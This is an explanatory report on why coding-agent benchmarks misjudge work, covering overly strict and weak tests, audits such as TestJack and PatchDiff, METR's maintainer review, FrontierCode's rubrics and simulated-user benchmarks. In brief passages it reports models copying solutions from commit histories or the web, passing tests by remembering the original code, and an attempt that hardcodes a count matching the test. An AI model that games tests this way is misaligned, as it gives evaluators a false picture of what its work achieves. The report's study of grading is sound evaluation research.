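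One of the tasks comes from Pylint, a Python code checker that includes a program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. The issue is a request for that program to read type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. A parameter declared as text should then appear in the diagram as "a : String".

The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called get_annotation, and one of the hidden test files begins by importing that function. Suppose an agent writes equally good code but calls its function read_type_hint. The test file then fails with an import error and none of its tests run, so the grader rejects the fix without checking any diagrams. The issue doesn't mention get_annotation, and the agent could have solved the problem without adding a new function.

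A task from the mathematics library SymPy shows the other common flaw. Its tests come from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with a function, and they cover all three. The task's description comes from only one of the issues, so models often fixed exactly what it described but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

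Models pass some of these tasks, sometimes by remembering details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the reference solution or details of the description for some tasks, which suggests that all three had seen those tasks in training. A test that enforces an unstated choice therefore favours models that remember the original code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

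Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common overly strict tests are in both benchmarks. They gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write from the description alone. Both models answered no for 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. On tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and agents' results, they flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best agents on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others.

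### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July 2026. OpenAI reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were found to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

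Some task descriptions are wrong rather than incomplete. One task is to write out the entries of a table of contents, and the description specifies the exact spacing. Its examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

Other tasks have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents chose it for only 4.1%.

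According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model would still have passed 56 of the 200 tasks that the AI agents identified as broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified.

Weak tests explain some of these passes, and a model can also guess an unstated detail correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A score of 80.3% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of requests the model fulfilled.

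### Passing changes that behave differently

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked whether three coding agents' passing changes on SWE-bench Verified were correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. When the researchers ran all the tests in each project, 7.8% of the passing changes failed.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool in which a language model writes tests that pass on the agent's change and fail on the reference solution, or the reverse. It found that 29.6% of the passing changes behaved differently from the reference solution. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand, using the issue, the project's code and both versions of the fix. They confirmed that 22 (28.6%) were wrong and 4 (5.2%) were right. For the other 51 (66.2%), they could not determine what the project's owners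 would have wanted.

One of the undecided changes concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The issue asked for a fix to an error that occurred when saving a chart to a file in a certain way. Both the agent's change and the reference solution stop the error, but nobody had specified what should happen to the chart's canvas, the object that displays it, when the chart is loaded from the file. In the reference solution, the loaded chart still has access to its canvas. In the agent's version, the canvas is empty, which is a common way to handle this kind of problem.

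Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11.0% of all passing changes are wrong, counting only those they could prove wrong. If all the undecided changes were wrong too, the figure would be roughly 30%. The agents in the study are old, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

### How TestJack checks a passing attempt

Comparing a change with the reference solution reveals differences without showing which ones matter. TestJack, the auditing system built by Yao and colleagues, looks for violations of the request instead, and uses the reference solution only to confirm its tests. It checks an attempt that has passed the hidden tests in these steps:

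1. An AI agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one without any change. Hidden tests that already pass on the unchanged copy provide no evidence that the attempt works.
2. The agent splits the request into separate requirements and notes which of them the hidden tests cover.
3. It searches the attempt for likely faults, such as code that no hidden test runs or a fixed value where the program should calculate one.
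4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the requirement. The test must fail on the attempt and pass on the reference solution.
5. A second agent judges each test against the request, without using the reference solution to infer requirements. It throws out tests of behaviour that the request doesn't call for.

If at least one valid test remains, TestJack counts the attempt as refuted, and anyone can run that test again to see the failure.

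Yao and colleagues describe the method with sets. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the hidden tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the request requires, and B(G) everything that the reference solution does. They assume that

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

In words, the tests check only required behaviour, and the reference solution does everything required. An attempt that passes the tests is guaranteed to be correct only within B(T). TestJack therefore searches B(P) \ B(T), the behaviour that is required but untested. PatchDiff's tests can also check B(G) \ B(P), the incidental behaviour of the reference solution. Tests written from the request alone would avoid this behaviour, but the model might get an expected result wrong. Running the test on the reference solution guards against that.

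The first part of the assumption is false for many tasks. The name get_annotation and the other details in OpenAI's list of overly strict tests are in B(T) but not in B(P). Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases aside. TestJack can therefore find wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections, so its corrections can only lower scores.

The researchers applied it to 4,487 passing attempts by Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks, and it refuted 1,545 of them.

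| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

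DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refuted attempts. This high share is surprising because its 113 tasks were written from scratch, with tests intended to accept any program that behaves as requested. The results for the two SWE-bench benchmarks come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made two attempts per task.

The low figure for SWE-bench Verified may not mean its tests are better. Its issues are often short, while a SWE-bench Pro task comes with a list of requirements. When a request states less, an auditor can find fewer violated requirements, and more of what the owner wants may remain undecided, as it did for Matplotlib.

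One SWE-bench Pro task comes from Navidrome, a program for streaming a music collection. The task is to keep track of each album's image files, and the request requires a new database column for their locations. The only hidden test used for grading checks that a folder scan finds cover.jpg. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt finds the file and adds the new field to the program's album records, but never creates the column. The test still passes because it doesn't store anything. The project's existing storage tests fail on the attempt with the message "no such column: image_files", but the benchmark doesn't run them.

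In another refuted attempt, the same model had to change how the book catalogue Open Library moves readers' notes from one record to another. The program should report how many notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. The model's code reports 1 whenever there are any conflicts, and the hidden test contains exactly one conflict. Yao and colleagues do not call the constant proof of cheating, because the request includes an example with "one failure". They refuted the attempt with further tests, including one in which a note without a conflict should have moved but didn't.

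### When most models skip a requirement

TestJack also has to decide which implied requirements an agent could have inferred. It uses the models themselves as readers. A model *skips* a requirement if most of its passing attempts on the task fail the test for it. Let ρ be the share of models that skip the requirement, among those with at least one passing attempt. The rule is then:

- If the request states the requirement, every attempt that fails the test is refuted, however many models skip it.
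- If the requirement is only implied and ρ is at most ½, TestJack treats it as inferable and refutes the attempts that fail.
- If the requirement is only implied and ρ is more than ½, TestJack treats it as ambiguous. It blames the request and does not refute an attempt on that basis.

By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks (25.7%) have at least one ambiguous requirement. One of these tasks is to add alerts to Updo, a program that monitors websites. After a site goes down, the program counts a set number of consecutive successful checks as a recovery, then sends a report that includes a counter of successful checks. With the number set to two, the reference solution resets the counter before sending the report and so reports 0, while all seven passing attempts report 2. Either is reasonable, and the request doesn't specify which value to report, so the rule correctly classifies the requirement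 as ambiguous.

The rule works less well if models have learned the same habits. Suppose every refund screen in a firm's existing code checks the advisor's permission, and a ticket asks for one more refund screen. A careful engineer would include the check. But if the models learned from tests that never include an unauthorised user, four out of six might leave it out. ρ would then be ⅔, so the rule would classify a clear requirement as ambiguous and excuse all four. Yao and colleagues recognise this problem, and add that many agents have instructions to make minimal changes and that models can misread a task in the same way.

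Shared habits can also make the rule err in the other direction. If five of six models subtract a coupon before a percentage discount, and the reference solution does too, ρ is only ⅙. If the reviewing agent then accepts a test for that order, the test would refute the sixth model's attempt, even though another shop owner might want the order it used. In the missile-interceptor experiment, many agents independently made the same geometrical mistake, which suggests that agreement among models is weak evidence about what a request means.

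ρ therefore measures how similarly the models behave, which depends only partly on how clear the request is. On the two SWE-bench benchmarks, where the study ran one model, ρ can only be 0 or 1. Yao and colleagues examined two of the 29 DeepSWE tasks in detail and found real ambiguity in both. Some of the other 27 may contain requirements that were clear but that many models skipped. Having each model list the requirements before it writes any code could help distinguish skipped requirements from ambiguous ones. If a model lists the permission check and then leaves it out, the request was clear enough.

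### Why repairing one error can worsen the other

DeepSWE's tests do not check Updo's counter, so all seven attempts pass. If the benchmark included the test that TestJack wrote, all seven would fail for making a reasonable choice. Adding tests to catch incorrect solutions can therefore cause a benchmark to reject valid ones.

A change has to pass every test, so adding a test can shrink the set of changes the grader accepts but never enlarge it. The new test can therefore reduce wrong acceptances, but it can also increase wrong rejections. Loosening a test has the opposite effects. A new test adds no wrong rejections only if every correct solution passes it, and whoever writes the test can't be sure of that without knowing which behaviour the owner requires.

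Researchers have tried both repairs on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu report that tests added by a system called SWE-ABS reject about 20% of the previously accepted changes from the 30 best agents. For the other repair, they had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen unstated requirements in the tasks they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 failed changes by the same agents, and 61% passed. Counting all the changes that passed as correct would give each agent between 33 and 60 more solved tasks out of 500.

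Both repairs probably go too far. SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the reference solution, so according to Yao and colleagues it can penalise an agent for the wording of an error message. On three of their benchmarks, TestJack's full audit refuted only about half of the attempts that SWE-ABS rejected. The other repair loosens tests, and one of these, for a Pylint task, accepts any absolute path that contains the tool's name, so a wrong answer such as /tmp/pylint would pass.

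Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither AI judge had flagged, and 29% of the changes that had failed on those tasks then passed. Most of these changes came from five tasks, and in four of them, the changes they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered.

TestJack's cheaper version has the same trade-off. It audits a few attempts at each task, then runs the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, this cut the cost by 84.6% but rejected 1,863 attempts, while the full audit rejected 1,265. The full audit had refuted only 49.2% of those 1,863. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified requests. A test that exposes a real fault in one attempt can reject another over a detail the request didn't specify.

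The same set of tasks can have many tests that reject correct fixes and many that accept wrong ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used to train agents. They counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an alternative fix that they had written and run, and that an AI model judged reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that was too strict. They then repaired or removed the faulty tasks. In a sample of the tasks they kept, 26.1% of the distinct changes that passed the tests were still wrong.

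Whether to loosen or tighten a test therefore has to be decided test by test. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) gives an example of each. One test checked that a program accepts a description in a certain format, but also required the program to convert descriptions from another format. Loosening the test allowed three changes that it had rejected to pass. Another test covered only five types of failure and accepted an incomplete change, so it was extended to the other types that the request called for.

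A third option is to keep the test unchanged and add the missing requirement to the request. Zhang and colleagues did this for part of SWE-Gym. In one task, adding one sentence raised a small model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts, which suggests that the model had lacked information rather than skill. Such repairs are difficult to write without giving away the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed the researchers' checks.

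SWE-bench Pro had used this approach from the start, but OpenAI's engineers still judged a third of its tasks broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a more thorough repair, which fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems that AI agents had flagged. To validate each repair, someone had to reimplement the task without seeing the existing solution.

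These repairs make the grading fairer, but once the request specifies the function name or the number of spaces, the agent no longer has to work out what the owner wants. Its score then measures how well it follows complete instructions, which the shop owner with the two-line coupon request hasn't written. Even code that passes every test may not satisfy the maintainers who decide whether to accept it.

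## Maintainers deciding whether to accept an agent's change

Maintainers know many requirements that aren't written in any issue or test, so they can settle cases like those that Wang, Pradel and Liu had to leave undecided. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which project maintainers reviewed agents' changes to their code.

### METR's blind review

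METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks from the maintainers' projects. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

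METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the change. For each change, a maintainer either accepted it or requested corrections, gave the main reason, and estimated its progress towards an acceptable version, from 0% to 100%.

The maintainers reviewed these mixed in with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes again.

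METR used this figure as a baseline. If maintainers accept 68 of every 100 changes that were once good enough for the project, a model as good as the human contributors would also score about 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 70, and has 34 changes accepted. The gap between its test score and its acceptance rate is 36 percentage points. Adjusting the acceptance rate to 34 / 0.68 = 50% reduces the gap to 20 points. The test score stays at 70% because all the human changes pass the tests.

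The gap averaged 34.9 points across the five models before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

The calculation counts every change that failed the tests as rejected. METR checked this assumption on the other 31 changes, which covered 27 issues and had all failed the tests, and found only one issue where a valid change had failed. That is surprisingly low for a benchmark in which OpenAI and others found many overly strict tests. But the sample is small, and a maintainer may have had some other reason to reject a change that failed an unfair test.

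### Why maintainers rejected accepted work

By dividing by 0.68, METR treats the rejections of human changes as noise. It assumes that a maintainer's decision depends partly on chance, and that this affects agents' changes as much as human ones. The ratings fit this explanation fairly well. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to an acceptable version, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

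But the projects' standards may also have risen since they accepted these changes. Which explanation is right determines whether adding reviewers would make maintainers a more reliable oracle. If each good change has a 68% chance of acceptance from any maintainer, a majority vote of three would accept about 76%, and larger panels would accept more. If instead today's maintainers would all accept the same 68% and all reject the rest, extra reviewers wouldn't change the result. We can't tell which is the case from METR's study because only one maintainer reviewed each change.

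The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the 34% in the example could be adjusted to between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. METR also notes that reviewers may have recognised some of the human changes, since their own projects contain them. If that made the reviewers more lenient, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted scores are too low.

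One maintainer's verdict on a change is therefore weak evidence about that change, but the average over hundreds of changes is much more reliable. The 24.2-point gap is about nine times its standard error.

### Wrong behaviour and poor style

The maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting corrections. "Core functionality" meant the change did not properly fix the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant it broke unrelated code. "Code quality" meant the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

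Only the first two concern what the program does. A change that copies ten lines instead of calling an existing function may give every user the right result, but a maintainer can still reasonably refuse it because somebody will have to maintain both copies. So METR's "roughly half" is not the share of passing changes that misbehave. Wang, Pradel and Liu's range of roughly 11% to 30% for the same benchmark is probably a better estimate of that share, although they studied different agents.

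The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not properly fix the issue. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Maintainers who request corrections may still accept a later version. Human contributors usually read the comments and improve their changes, and many of the 47 human changes had probably been revised this way. The models had one attempt and no feedback. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems.

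Other features of the study could have helped or hurt the models' results. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, which made reviewing harder, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The maintainers were paid, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which may have made them stricter than usual. The tasks were small, with human changes averaging about 17 lines.

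The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. Across the five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR regards this as weak evidence. When it included only the models that were the best when released, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Criteria that maintainers write in advance

Maintainers can't review every attempt by every new model, so Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode has them write down their standards once for tests and AI models to apply repeatedly. The first version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

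Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), the company has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the grading.

The agent receives a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a new human contributor would.

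A maintainer of the project writes the criteria for judging the result. A change must meet every *blocking* criterion before the maintainer would accept it, while *non-blocking* criteria cover desirable qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change scores the combined weight of the criteria it meets. For example, if the blocking criteria carry 70% of the weight, readability 20% and type safety 10%, a change that fails only the readability criterion scores 80%.

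| Question about the change | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does it solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the agent's code |
| Does it break anything, and does it meet the formatting rules? | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | Those tests must fail on the old code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, and sometimes a model's judgement |
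| Does it suit the project's design and conventions? | A model grades it against the maintainer's written description |

Adapting the tests deals with cases like the Pylint task, whose tests depended on the name get_annotation. A tool called mutagent has a language model change such a name in the tests, or in the agent's code, before the tests run as usual. This works only if the model recognises which differences are superficial. If it also changed an expected price from 40.97 to 42.47 to match the agent's output, the test would no longer check anything useful.

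The requirement that the agent's own tests fail on the old code is easier to satisfy than it looks. A test that calls a newly added function will fail because the function doesn't exist there, whether or not the test examines the function's result.

A maintainer who asks for one bug fix usually doesn't want the agent to reorganise three other files too, but rarely says so in the request. Acceptance criteria can enforce this limit by naming files that the agent may or may not touch, capping the number of changed lines, or having a model check that the edits stay inside one function.

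### Attacking the criteria

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get the grading to accept it. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference and checks that the criteria do not reject it. Cognition also asks Devin to look for ways to cheat.

The first attack resembles PROBE's search for wrong programs that satisfy a property, but a maintainer, unlike PROBE's model, has the authority to decide what counts as wrong. The second attack catches wrong rejections, which TestJack's audit does not cover.

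The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread between 0% and 100%. Other contributors and a Cognition researcher review every task. For a random subset, researchers attempt the task themselves to see whether the instructions are clear enough. This check matters because authors know their projects so well that they may overestimate what a newcomer could infer.

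Lu and colleagues credit this process with an 81% reduction in grading errors. It is hard to tell exactly what improved, because they apply the figure in one place to wrong acceptances compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another to all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks.

Each task took the authors more than 40 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. The 150 tasks therefore took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. SWE-bench took its hidden tests from existing pull requests, with almost no effort. At 40 hours a task, writing criteria for a training collection as large as the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited would take 80,000 hours, which is a serious obstacle for developers who want to use such rubrics as training rewards.

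A benchmark can reuse its criteria for every model it tests, but a company that wants one fee-reversal screen would use its criteria only once. The 40 hours spent writing them might well be longer than an engineer needs to build the screen. The company could still write a short list of the most important rules.

### A rejected change with the right output

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The task is to send them all through a new function, LOG_WARNING. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and print to standard error, even if the user hasn't asked for detailed output.

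Some warnings are several lines long. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the right text in the right order, but the change scores zero because a blocking criterion requires the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING.

The maintainer's objection is about later changes to the program. Suppose the project changes LOG_WARNING next year to write to a log file. With Opus's version, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. Tests of the current output can't detect this, because the output is correct until somebody changes the function.

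The request asks for every warning message to use the new function, and a careful reader could take "message" to include all its lines. Another reader could think changing the first line was enough, since only that line has the prefix. Some maintainers would probably accept the change and correct the remaining lines themselves.

FrontierCode scores this change zero, the same as a change that prints no warnings. It publishes two measures, the score and the *pass rate* (the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion), and neither separates faulty behaviour from poor design. A low score therefore doesn't measure the share of programs that do the wrong thing.

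### Scores in two versions

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply roughly 87% on the easiest 50. Lu and colleagues emphasise the 13.4%, which covers only the hardest third of the benchmark.

Version 1.1 of FrontierCode gave a score of zero to attempts that had looked up solutions on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in October, and every model in the comparison scored lower on it.

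| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points lower than on 1.1 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

Scores fell because the tasks changed, not because the models got worse. The new tasks come from 55% more projects, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. They also have 43% more blocking criteria, and failing any one of these reduces the score to zero. If a model had a 95% chance of meeting each blocking criterion independently, it would pass about 60% of tasks with ten such criteria, but only 49% with fourteen. Scores from versions 1.1 and 2.0 therefore can't be compared to measure progress.

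Scores on version 2.0 have risen quickly. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Because an accepted change can earn less than full marks, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts met every blocking criterion.

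OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models followed about a week later and did not beat that result. *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, a comparison on the Polish technology site Tabletowo, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 44.2%, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 43.8%, and Fable 5.2 at 45.6%. The Fable 5.2 score is 3.5 points below the figure from Anthropic's launch. Different settings for how long the model reasons could explain the difference, which suggests that a gap of two or three points between leading models means little.

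### Thoroughness against restraint

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls "thoroughness". The thoroughness criteria cover correctness conditions that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code, so they are close to what TestJack calls *implied* behaviour. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program and a related part contains the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

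This part of FrontierCode bears most directly on unstated requirements, because an agent that misses the second bug leaves the program misbehaving. It also conflicts with the limits on scope. Fixing the related bug is thorough, but tidying the code around it may go too far, and an agent can't tell from the short request how much change the maintainer would accept.

FrontierCode and TestJack also treat shared omissions differently. If most models leave the second bug in place, TestJack classifies the requirement as ambiguous and doesn't penalize them. In FrontierCode, the maintainer decides whether the requirement was inferable, however many models miss it. FrontierCode's approach avoids rewarding a bad habit that all the models have learned, but it makes their results depend on one expert's idea of what is obvious.

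In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted. Cognition attributes much of its revision work to small errors that its reviewers found, including a security flaw in one project's existing code, which it reported to the maintainers. Like METR's 68%, this suggests that a maintainer who accepted a change might ask for more after thinking about it for a week.

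### Private business software

All of these maintainers work on open-source projects, and METR's three projects are tools for programmers and data scientists. FrontierCode includes some applications, such as the workplace chat program Mattermost. But open-source projects usually have public discussions and written contribution rules, while a company's reasons for a rule may exist only in somebody's memory.

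The size and privacy of company code do not seem to be the main obstacle for coding agents. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test on 65 of the company's merged changes. Snowflake is a data company that makes its own coding agent. All but three of the changes come from a private codebase with 17 million lines, not counting tests. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts.

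However, hidden tests graded those attempts, and no engineer decided whether to accept them. Snowflake had also removed candidate tasks whose tests required exact wording or more than a description could specify. This made the grading fairer but removed many of the tasks that depend on unstated requirements. Snowflake says its engineers' changes rarely come with a written explanation, so an agent working on an ordinary ticket there would have less information than one attempting these tasks. The private subset of *SWE-Bench Pro*, which comes from start-ups' code, also relies on tests.

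METR's basic finding that passing tests is easier than passing review probably holds inside companies, which have their own coding conventions and old code to protect. The percentages may differ, because a small team in a hurry might accept untidy code that scikit-learn's maintainers would send back, but might also have many more business rules that aren't written in the ticket.

The person who reviews an open-source library's code often also has a say in what the library should do, but in a company the reviewer and the person who sets the requirements are usually different people. An engineer reviewing the fee-reversal code could confirm that it is tidy, follows the firm's conventions and fixes every related screen, and still approve a version that lets advisors refund $5,000 without a supervisor's approval. The compliance officer who knows the rule may not be able to read the code, but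 could notice the missing approval step by using the finished screen.

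## Applications built from a vague request

The compliance officer can spot a missing approval step by using the finished screen, but the agent could have asked about approvals before writing code. Researchers test both approaches with *simulated users*, AI models that play the person who wants the software.

### Tests that operate the application

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) brought the grading of coding agents closer to what a customer sees. According to *SWE-Clar*, SWE-Lancer's programming tasks are changes to the code of Expensify, an expenses application, and each is priced at what a freelancer on Upwork earned for it. Its human-written end-to-end tests run the whole application and operate the interface as a customer would.

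A unit test usually calls one function directly. If the "Approve" button on an expense screen isn't connected to the function that approves expenses, unit tests of that function still pass, but an end-to-end test that clicks the button and then looks up the expense fails. DryRun found this kind of fault in agents' code for limiting users' requests. End-to-end tests also don't depend on the names of internal functions, so they can accept solutions built differently.

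They still need an expected result, and somebody has to choose it for the coupon checkout. SWE-Lancer's agents cannot ask the customer, but agents in several later benchmarks can.

### Questions to a simulated user

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, gave agents deliberately vague requests for 480 programs in 12 programming languages. They made each task from an existing open-source project:

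1. They kept a project only if it passed its own tests, then converted those tests into inputs and expected outputs that work for a program in any language.
2. An AI model wrote a complete requirements document based on the project's behaviour.
3. A model rewrote the document as a short request from a non-technical manager. On average this cut it from 6,764 tokens to 276. The omitted requirements went into a set of records.
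4. The agent receives the short request and can ask the simulated user up to 16 questions.
5. The agent builds the program from scratch, and the tests compare its output with the original project's.

The simulated user can answer only from the records, so it can't invent requirements, and every agent works towards the same program. It covers at most three points per reply, volunteers nothing, and gives a fixed refusal if a question matches no record.

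Claude Opus 4.8 did best overall, passing 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, and the weakest of the six models, MiniMax-M2.5, passed 0.8%. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 programs passed every test. The tasks have no graphical interfaces, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work.

Models that uncovered more of the hidden requirements by asking questions didn't always write better programs. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% and Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6%, but Opus's programs scored a point higher.

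### Missing information and weak programming

An agent can fail such a task because it never learned a requirement or because it couldn't implement one. To separate these causes, Peng and colleagues gave the models versions of the 50 smallest tasks with more of the requirements in the initial request. One version restored some of the hidden points, another hid only a few details, and a third was the complete document. A fourth version attached every question-and-answer record to the vague request, so the agent didn't have to ask for anything.

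Four of the six models did best with the complete document and worse with the attached records. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 didn't follow this pattern, and scores didn't always rise with each step towards the complete document. If missing information had been the only obstacle, the records should have worked about as well as the document, but the agents also had trouble combining scattered answers into a coherent design.

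*SWE-Clar* shows the split more clearly. A program passes a task only if it meets all of the task's requirements, of which there are about five on average. Two inexpensive models attempted all 100 tasks under three conditions.

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
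| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| Incomplete request, questions before coding | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Luna failed 94 tasks without questions, 51 with questions, and 25 with complete requirements. Missing information therefore accounts for roughly seven in ten of the 94 failures, and the proportion for Flash is similar. The models may still program well in general despite the remaining failures, because a program with a 93% chance of meeting each of five requirements has only about a 70% chance of meeting them all, if the chances are independent.

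Stronger models may fail for a different mix of reasons. GPT-6 Astra had the best result with questions, 67%, but the study didn't test it under the other two conditions.

When an agent changes existing software, the code can supply some of what the request omits. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong et al., 2026) tests how well agents use this information on 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 projects. It compares each request with the accepted change and the surrounding discussion, and finds an average of 4.5 important points left implicit per request. In one task, the program OpenRefine wrongly removes spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The request doesn't say that comma-separated imports must stay the same, but a fix that changes both would be wrong.

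The agents couldn't ask questions, and on average they solved 31.5% of the tasks. An AI model judged where each failed attempt first went wrong. Depending on the agent and model, between 24.5% and 46.0% of all attempts failed because of a missed requirement. In most set-ups this was the most common cause of failure, ahead of poor planning and faulty code.

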